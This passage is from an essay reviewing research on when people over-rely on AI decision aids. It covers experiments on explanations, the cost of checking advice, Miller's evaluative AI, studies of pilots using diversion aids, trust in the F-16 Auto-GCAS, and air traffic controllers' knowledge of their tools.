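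The obstacles also did not improve the overall result. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy on the rest from roughly 72% to 67%. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy mental effort gained more from the obstacles than others did.

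The experiment is good evidence that people overlooked a clearly visible clue. But it had no condition in which people saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so it cannot show that the explanation made them more reliant than the advice alone would have. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for that claim.

### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They reported the results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

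Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to either result, nor did displaying its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus less on both topics and more on how people and AI divide the work.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that explanations do nothing.

The test compares experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two groups differed in many other ways. It also groups all kinds of explanation together, from highlighted words to paragraphs that express a lot of confidence. If explanations help in some cases and hurt in others, as Bansal and colleagues found, the average effect will be close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to test how explanations combine with other factors, such as the type of AI.

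Their follow-up on generative AI appears to point the other way. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract their data. The agents arrived at 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, working with AI improved people's results more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and their checks of the agents' work were small.

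Even if the link is real, it does not show better judgement, because people can improve on their own performance just by copying a stronger AI. Take the second operator from the earlier example, who follows 80% of the aid's advice, whether right or wrong, and gets 78 of 100 decisions right. Suppose explanations persuade this operator to follow 95% of the advice, just as indiscriminately. The operator now follows 76 right recommendations and 19 wrong ones, and gets 70% of the other five cases right, for a total of 79.5. The score rises by 1.5, but the operator follows 19 wrong recommendations instead of 16. *AutoAnalysis* reports no such link between explanations and the person and AI together outperforming either one alone, which would be harder to achieve by copying.

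### When a check is worth its cost

The main reply is that people skip checks when the effort seems greater than the benefit, and that a good explanation can make checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In their experiments, people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where following the AI's explanation can take much less work than solving the maze, whereas on easy mazes it saves little.

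The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that an aid is wrong 5% of the time, that acting on wrong advice costs 100 units, and that a check catches an error 60% of the time. On average, a check then saves

0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3 units.

If the check takes 4 units of time and attention, the operator does better to skip it, even though she will sometimes follow bad advice. If an explanation reduces this to 2 units, the check becomes worth making. An explanation could also help her catch more errors. A check that takes 4 units would break even if she caught 80% of errors.

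*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Highlighted words in a beer review do this poorly, because the reader still has to read the review to know whether its author liked the beer. The fog note on the captain's display works well because she can check it against the current weather report in a few seconds, whereas a suitability score of 0.87 for the airport would give her nothing to compare.

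The cost-of-checking account and the competence cue are compatible, because one explanation can both lower the cost of checking and make the aid seem more competent. Suppose a confident paragraph lowers the cost of the check to 2 units but also persuades the operator that the aid is wrong only 2% of the time. She skips the check because it now seems to be worth only 1.2 units, although it is really still worth 3. This calculation also assumes that checking never does harm. If checking led her to reject 2% of the right advice, at the same loss of 100 units each time, she would lose 1.9 units on average, and the check would be worth only 1.1.

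In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go much further in criticising explanations. They want researchers to stop trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, and instead to have qualified experts test the models' outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They criticise the common technique of using a second, simpler model to approximate what the first one did. They explicitly exempt systems whose workings people can read directly, so the criticism largely does not apply to NASA's landing planners, whose reasons came from calculations that engineers had designed.

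### Results from 2026

If the effort of checking matters, the same kind of explanation should help on some tasks and fail on others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something like this in three experiments, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

The first study used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Each of the 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. People were more confident after the explanation but no more accurate, much as the competence-cue account predicts.

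A second experiment on the same kind of puzzle compared separate groups of 20 people, and no form of support significantly outperformed the AI's answer alone. A third experiment used LSAT questions, again with 20 people in each group. The researchers chose questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on exactly 60% of them.

| What people saw on the LSAT questions | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
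|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as they would if their judgement had improved. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, helped much less, so evidently it matters how an explanation is written as well as whether there is one.

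A likely reason for the difference between tasks is that an LSAT argument is made of words, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the question and see where it fails. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a verbal description to shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. This is a guess, because Cohen and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking. The groups were also small, and even the best one failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests that one of them was misreported.

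In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who were good at the task and cared about it. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI partners from 16 systems. On the questions that the teams discussed, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AI partners, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

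By the researchers' measure, overreliance was rare (1.7%) and underreliance somewhat more common (3.9%). Players had to commit to a decision before seeing any advice, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much this helped.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% increase in players switching from wrong answers to right ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because players can immediately check a cited clue against the question. The best signs that an AI's answer was correct were whether its explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether the reasoning was coherent. But players' choices were more closely related to surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Citing evidence was the only feature among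 the strongest predictors of both correct answers and players' choices. The study was observational, so the systems that cited evidence well may have been better systems or faced easier questions.

Koch adds another condition from a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues, in which explanations improved people's sense of when to hand a decision to the AI if they showed how the model's reasoning differed from theirs. This suggests that a note on why the aid rejected the airport the captain had in mind would help her more than a longer argument for the one it chose.

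### From paid volunteers to trained operators

Hardly any of the participants in these studies were doing their own jobs. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review. Buçinca and colleagues paid theirs $2.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, and chose meals as the subject because experts such as doctors and judges are hard to recruit. A captain, by contrast, has years of training, is responsible for the result, and is carrying passengers.

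On the cost-of-checking account, a check is more valuable in an aircraft because the loss from a mistake is far greater. But an aid that regulators have approved should also be wrong much less often, which makes each check less valuable. If it errs once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 20, the loss from a mistake has to be 5,000 units instead of 100 for the same check to be worth 3. High stakes alone therefore do not guarantee that operators will check, especially when the aid has usually been right in their experience.

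Knowledge of the task may matter more. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, when people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people alone scored 81% on photographs of birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the captain should be harder to mislead about runways and weather than about a forecast of engine wear from thousands of sensor readings.

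The direct evidence on expertise is mixed. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in *AutoAnalysis* workers recruited through crowdsourcing sites gained less from AI than other people. Neither result is specific to explanations. Gor and colleagues' players knew their subject and seldom took bad advice, but skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI, and one of the strongest teams relied on it too little. Buçinca and colleagues note that experts use mental shortcuts too, and studies have also found overreliance among pilots choosing airports. Driving experiments with faulty explanations also test for overreliance.

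Operators and experimental participants also differ in how much practice they get, though this may not favour operators. When their two AI partners disagreed, Gor and colleagues' players picked the right AI answer more often as the tournaments went on, rising from 27% to 75%. They learned the correct answer soon after each question, as did the people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, but a captain who accepts a diversion and lands safely rarely finds out whether another airport would have been better.

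## The view that AI should support the operator's own reasoning

Some researchers argue that people judge AI advice badly because it reaches them as a finished answer, and that explaining the answer better does not solve this problem. For example, a diversion aid that explains its choice of airport has still chosen the airport. These researchers would prefer software that helps operators work towards their own decisions.

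### Starting from the answer

When the display proposes an airport, the captain naturally looks for something wrong with it. This is *backward reasoning*, which starts from a conclusion and then checks the facts for and against it. In *forward reasoning*, she would start from the facts, such as the sick passenger, the fuel on board and the fog, then think of possible airports and compare them. Both methods may lead her to the same airport, but the choices are more likely to differ when the aid has left something out, as NASA's landing planner did with the medical emergency. This is because a person reasoning backwards tends to check only what is on the screen.

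*Recommendation-centred support* gives the operator a finished decision to accept or reject. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (Miller, 2023) compares it to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence about what people would use, because Buçinca and colleagues' participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

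Miller's more substantial point is that a recommendation gives people a second problem. The captain has to decide both where to land and whether the aid's reasoning is sound. Most explanations help only with the second decision. They list what favours the aid's airport and what counts against the others, so a captain who prefers a different airport isn't told what favours it.

### Evidence for and against

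Miller calls his alternative *evaluative AI*. The system may narrow the options to a manageable number, but it does not have to pick the best one. The person chooses an option to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against it. The person then either examines another option or decides.

His example is a doctor diagnosing a mark on a patient's skin. The screen highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the mark's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the mark's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for images of skin lesions.

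The software calculates a *weight of evidence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 60% of lesions of one type bleed and 20% of all others do, bleeding has a weight of log 3 in favour of that type. An observation that is equally probable either way has a weight of zero, and one that is less probable if the hypothesis is true has a negative weight.

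Miller cites a 2003 study in which Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists. The best ones settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Miller therefore does not ask people to distrust their first ideas, but an evaluative aid would make it easier to look for evidence against them. He thinks that forcing people to decide before they see the AI's advice would not help with this, because the advice would still support only the AI's own answer.

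He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and experiments have produced mixed results on this. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), participants judged from six features whether houses were low, medium or high in price. Evidence for and against each option made them more accurate and less reliant on the AI than recommendations did, with slightly more underreliance. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median, given 20 facts about each. They could click for evidence on either side and earned a bonus for accuracy. Evaluative AI brought no significant improvement, and participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz showed none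 until people asked for it, which may partly explain the different results.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for an effect that accuracy scores would miss. They asked 290 members of the public in Britain to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

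The groups did differ in how much evidence they required before accepting a theme. In signal detection theory, this threshold is a number called the *criterion*, where zero is neutral and a higher number is more cautious. The baseline was 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, not a significant change.

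People who start out very cautious may benefit from becoming less so, though Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, a moderate ability to tell real themes from false ones, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes accepted from 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes accepted from 5% to 9%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It is worrying that people may make the trade without deciding to, and that explanations were associated with the largest shift.

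### How pilots prepare for a diversion

Miller intended evaluative AI for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore. A diversion is rare and important, but the crew may have little time. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, therefore asked pilots how they make diversion decisions and what help they would want.

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed four pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*. The pilots worried less about the display than about what would happen when a situation exceeded the AI's abilities. They expected the AI to become a burden when they were busiest.

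The next interviews used two clickable mock-ups of a diversion aid. One ranked airports by criteria that the pilot had set. The other did not rank airports, but throughout the flight it flagged facts that needed attention, such as a storm on the route. The second design is an example of *continuous support*, which keeps evaluating the situation for the operator without proposing a decision. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported on the first three pilots, and *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) reported on eight. The two papers share some quotations, so they are best read as reports on one growing study.

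These pilots described a diversion as a process that starts long before anything goes wrong. They carry extra fuel if the weather at the destination looks doubtful. During normal flight they keep checking which nearby airports could take them, so they always have a backup plan. One recalled that when he diverted near Nice, "we just executed our plan". If an emergency leaves little time, pilots mostly check whether the first available airport will work, but with more time they compare several and consider what the airline would prefer.

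Seven of the eight pilots said that they would use an aid only if they could rely on it. When the researchers asked how they would cope if it lacked some relevant fact, one pilot answered that an aid he had to question "occupies me more than making the decision myself". In other words, these pilots were unwilling to decide case by case how much to trust the aid during an emergency.

However, six of the pilots said they would double-check the aid, and five said they would decide for themselves before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction as *appropriation*, in which people fit a tool to their own purposes, including ones its designers did not foresee. On this account, the pilots wanted to use the aid's information in their own reasoning without also having to assess the aid. None of them asked how the algorithm worked, but one wanted to know whether the data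 were new or half a day old, which a captain would also need to know about a fog report.

Of the eight pilots Storath and colleagues interviewed, five preferred the ranked list and two the unobtrusive hints, though five also said they would like a combination. After the first three interviews, the researchers had thought pilots preferred the hints. The interviews do not show that pilots would rather do without recommendations. The pilots had only watched demonstrations, and half of them saw little difference in what the two designs did. One pilot gave a reason for following a recommendation that was unrelated to its quality. If a flight ended badly, he said, a screenshot from a certified aid could help him defend his decision in court.

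### Four versions of a diversion aid

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, turned the two designs into a working aid and tested it with 32 professional pilots from German airlines. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours, and all but two were first officers. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320, with the aid on a tablet, and thought aloud while making decisions.

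Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying times and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each version:

- The plain version offered this information once an emergency began, without any evaluation.
- The recommendation version also appeared only in an emergency. It sorted the airports by score, marked up to three as recommended, and highlighted possible problems in yellow or red.
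- The continuous version highlighted possible problems from normal flight onwards and adjusted the highlights when the pilot entered the type of emergency. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The score was a weighted sum that the researchers had tuned by hand, without machine learning. It combined so many criteria that a pilot could not easily work out why one airport ranked first.

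All the pilots faced the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The aid favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice meant to establish trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this suggestion, because four other pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who used the plain version of the aid. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro. The researchers therefore could not learn anything about overreliance from this scenario.

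In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there. The researchers modelled the scenario on a real event in which Hanover had filled up. They told any pilot who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of capacity. They had also told every pilot beforehand that the AI ignored anything missing from the table.

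| Airport-closure scenario | Plain | Recommendations | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The last row counts the pilots who raised the traffic problem, and by this measure the combined version did as well as the plain one. The results differ slightly from those for avoiding Hanover because some pilots with the plain or continuous version chose Berlin for reasons other than traffic, such as its being closer. Recommendations alone did worst on both measures. Only three pilots in that group did not start from the recommended airports, and the two who thought of traffic were among them.

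Zhang and colleagues compared each AI version with the plain one, using a one-sided test for an increase in overreliance. The increase was significant for recommendations alone (p = 0.02), but not for continuous support (p = 0.14) or the combination (p = 0.28). A two-sided test would give p = 0.04 for recommendations, and neither the one-sided nor the two-sided result would be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Each group had only eight pilots, so if one more pilot with the plain version had chosen Hanover, the one-sided p-value for recommendations would have risen to about 0.07.

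Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots with the plain version. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 0.92 to 39.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a nearly fortyfold increase.

The case for continuous support depends on how the AI versions compare with one another, but the researchers did not test those differences. The same one-sided test, applied to their counts, gives p = 0.30 for recommendations versus continuous support and p = 0.16 for recommendations versus the combination. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that recommendations alone can narrow pilots' thinking, but much weaker evidence that continuous support prevents this.

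The plain version, which had no AI, led the fewest pilots to Hanover. In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit of the aid was having so much information quickly available in one place, which the plain version also provided. Seventeen pilots were in favour of recommendations and 11 were against.

### How long the pilots took

Zhang and colleagues expected pilots with continuous support to avoid more errors but take longer than pilots with recommendations. They did not take longer. After the engine failure, all three AI versions were faster on average than the plain one:

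| Engine-failure scenario | Average time saved against the plain version | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | 0.066 |
| Continuous support | 99 seconds | 0.025 |
| Combined | 119 seconds | 0.006 |

The differences between the AI versions were not significant at the usual limit of 0.05, and neither was the 85-second saving, though the researchers accepted results below 0.1. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Pilots with the plain version decided about as fast as those with either kind of support by itself. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry and decision times did not differ significantly.

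The pilots' comments while deciding suggest why the combination was quick in the medical emergency. Many had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight pilots with the combination then used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had in mind, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. The others in that second group had to start checking an airport they had not yet considered.

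### Why red highlights still influenced the choice

Half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although nothing on their screens recommended it. The highlights seem to have influenced some of them. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with braking conditions of "medium to good", and the aid marked this in red. Pilots with the plain version mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many pilots who saw the highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they thought the braking conditions were acceptable. One said this was why he had looked at Hanover. Three of the eight pilots with continuous support deliberately looked for airports without highlights.

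A red cell therefore works as a small recommendation. Someone has decided how wet a runway must be before its cell turns red, and a pilot who counts red cells adopts that person's judgement. Cockpit habits may make pilots more likely to do this. In the 2021 interviews, a pilot said he only checked that his hydraulic pressure was in the green range and did not interpret the reading. This saves effort on a gauge that measures one thing, but an airport can have no red cells and still be a poor choice. Hanover's main drawback was its traffic, and the aid had no column for that.

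### Whether there is time to prepare

Miller accepts that evaluative AI needs time and will probably not reduce mental effort. A captain with a dying passenger does not have time to work through the evidence on seven airports. The pilots said they do much of this work before an emergency. One said, "I don't like to wait with my planning until the emergency occurs." Another had made only four or five diversions in twelve years, and doubted that pilots would accept an aid they used only for diversions. Continuous support would let them use ordinary flights to learn how the aid behaves.

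The 2024 experiment supports this view only for emergencies like those pilots had prepared for. In the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had made during normal flight. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept flying, so they had to reorient themselves. When Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination. Preparation helped little in the only scenario that exposed overreliance.

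Zhang and colleagues concluded that a recommendation should come late, to confirm or challenge an option the pilot already has, and that continuous support needs additional safeguards after an interruption. A challenge can help a pilot reconsider, as it did for one who kept relaxing the aid's criteria but could not make it recommend the airport he favoured.

Emergency clinicians are also short of time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision aids for time-critical medical events, describes a similar proposal called information-driven support, in which the AI brings information together and helps clinicians assess their own hypotheses.

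Some of the pilots proposed that the aid withhold its recommendation until they had decided for themselves. One compared this with good practice between a captain and first officer. If the captain names an airport first, the first officer will probably agree, so the captain should let the first officer speak first. However, a crew in a hurry may be reluctant to wait for the aid's advice.

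## The view that trust should rest on testing, training and experience

Most of the airline pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted a diversion aid they could simply rely on. Pilots treat much of their equipment this way. They trust an engine because engineers have tested it, a regulator has certified it, instructors have taught them its limits, and they have flown with it. This section examines the view that trust in AI should have the same basis, and that explanations during the task add little.

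In Lee and See's terms, this view bases trust mainly on performance. The captain would learn in a simulator that her aid ignores hospitals until she enters a medical emergency into it, so she would already know when to rely on it if a passenger collapsed over the ocean.

The best evidence for the view comes from a fighter aircraft whose software takes the controls without asking.

### How the collision avoidance system takes control

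F-16 pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded, or unconscious from a hard turn. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Warning systems had not solved the problem because they were prone to false alarms and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) therefore flies the recovery itself. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

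The software predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with the terrain, and calculates how much time is left to start a recovery that would clear the ground. When 1.5 seconds remain, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and then returns control to the pilot.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three principles the system's designers followed, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came third because pilots can switch the system off. Many would do so if it kept interrupting low-level flights and attacks, and it could not prevent crashes while it was off.

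To find out how late a recovery could start, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The 1.5-second margin came from these flights. Engineers call it the *nuisance budget*, the time between the moment when pilots would stop considering an automatic recovery needless and the last moment when one would still work.

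Earlier efforts had defined a needless activation by height above the ground. An aircraft descending at 20 metres a second loses 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 200 metres a second loses 300. Activation at a single height would come too early for the first aircraft or too late for the second.

According to Lyons and colleagues, the avoidance of false alarms was the most important factor in the test pilots' trust. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had been trained to fly.

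The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over. Because they were unconscious, an explanation could not have helped them at the time.

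### How pilots came to trust it

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014), Koltai, Ho and colleagues reported on 15 test pilots with a median of 2.5 years' experience of the system. Eleven of them marked on a graph how much they had trusted it at first, how much they trusted it now, and how capable they thought it was. They tended to trust it too little at first, given how capable they thought it was, and their current trust was still slightly below the ideal level. Because the pilots judged the capability themselves, the graph shows that they felt their trust was about right, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the system's actual record. They had also helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased them in its favour.

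Most of the test pilots trusted the engineers and managers, and some said the team's reputation had raised their trust before they flew with the system. Rumours lowered trust. One was that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, but that aircraft did not have the system installed.

Researchers then followed the system into ordinary squadrons between 2015 and 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarizes three yearly rounds of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots:

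| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust in the system | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and it often confused them. Some units flew with it switched off, and others switched it off for formation flying. There were many early errors, and Lyons notes that "attribution" and technical information were key to how pilots dealt with them. It apparently mattered whether pilots could find out what had gone wrong and why, which is a form of explanation, though one they could use on the ground.

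The turning point came in the second year with a cockpit video of the system saving a student pilot. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what is probably the same video, which shows the view through the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, later hosted a foreign trainee whom the system had saved, along with his instructor. By the third year, Lyons writes, the video had become "kind of legendary" among pilots.

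Even then, about two-thirds of the pilots had never had the system take over from them. Their trust rested largely on other people's experience, which they learned about through stories, the video and the training course. They could also practise with a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which flies a recovery when the pilot asks for one, and so feel the manoeuvre without coming within seconds of a crash.

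The field research supports the claim that performance and training can build trust, but it can't separate their effects, because pilots received better training, heard about more saves and saw engineers work on the system's faults in the same few years. The evidence that trust rose is also much stronger than the evidence that it became accurate, and "very high and universal" trust would be worrying if the system deserved less. A video of a successful recovery shows that the system can work, but not how often it fails.

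Some test pilots had seen how too much trust in Auto-GCAS might change their flying. Three of the 15 told Koltai and colleagues that they would fly differently with it, and one said that he was already more comfortable flying lower. Designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before. Some pilots also thought that the system would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves, which could lead them to rely on it too little.

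### The chevrons

Auto-GCAS does give pilots some information in flight. When it detects a possible collision, two arrowheads, or *chevrons*, appear at the left and right of the head-up display. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when 1.5 seconds remain, which is when the pull-up begins. The pilot can see an activation coming and pull up first.

In terms of Chen's three levels, the chevrons show what the system is doing and what will happen next, but not why. The pilot hardly needs a reason, because the system takes control for only one purpose. A diversion aid may recommend an airport for a dozen reasons, so a pair of arrows could not give the captain enough information.

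Pilots liked the chevrons from the first year of operational use, when trust in the system was still moderate at best. Lyons records that the chevrons helped make the system predictable. This is a problem for the view that certification and experience are enough, particularly as few of these pilots had experienced an activation. Transparency in this case gave pilots more experience to learn from, because a pilot who flies low and sees the chevrons approach each other and then separate learns something about the system's limits even if it never takes over.

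The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who worked on development typically wanted them off, while those who tested the system for operational use wanted them on. The main worry was that pilots would treat the chevrons as a gauge and fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots flew with and without them. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the pilots' approval whether the chevrons made flying safer.

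By the third year, squadrons had included the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which pilots dive towards targets on the ground. Pilots may have been using the chevrons sensibly as an early warning, or as a gauge, as some test pilots had feared.

Koltai and colleagues also suggested that operational pilots might not need the chevrons if test pilots had already used them to calibrate their trust during development. But test pilots' calibrated trust does not automatically transfer to operational pilots, and the squadrons' early confusion suggests that operational pilots had to learn the system for themselves.

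### How controllers learn their tools' weaknesses

Needless activations mattered so much partly because an F-16 pilot cannot ignore a pull-up. Air traffic controllers tolerate far more false alerts, which they can ignore.

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed air traffic controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The controllers use software that predicts when two aircraft might come too close. One said that at least half of the conflicts a tool displayed were never real, and that controllers had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another estimated that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", and said he had learned to be careful in the kinds of situation where it had caught him out before.

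Procter and Rouncefield describe this as knowing the tool's *trust contours*, the boundaries between situations where it deserves more trust and those where it deserves less. Lee and See would call it specificity.

Controllers work in *watches*, groups who share the same shifts, and they learn a tool's weaknesses partly by observing one another's methods and swapping tips. Different watches use the same equipment in somewhat different ways, so what a controller knows about a tool is partly specific to their watch, and colleagues keep revising it. This spreads knowledge efficiently, although it could presumably spread bad habits just as well.

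The study shows how controllers believe they sort good alerts from bad, but not how often they are right. A controller who dismisses an alert usually gives the aircraft another instruction or watches them, so he may never learn whether the alert was spurious. The tools were also conventional, although Procter and Rouncefield did the study for Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents that could manage air traffic. They wanted to know what controllers would need from such agents.

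Part of their answer is explainability. They write that controllers will have to connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances that produce it, and that techniques for explaining the agent will be "critically important" for this. A controller can learn from experience that an alert is often wrong when two aircraft are climbing, because the pattern is simple and comes up every day. But an agent that weighs hundreds of factors may have weaknesses that nobody could find by watching it.

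### What pilots' associations ask for

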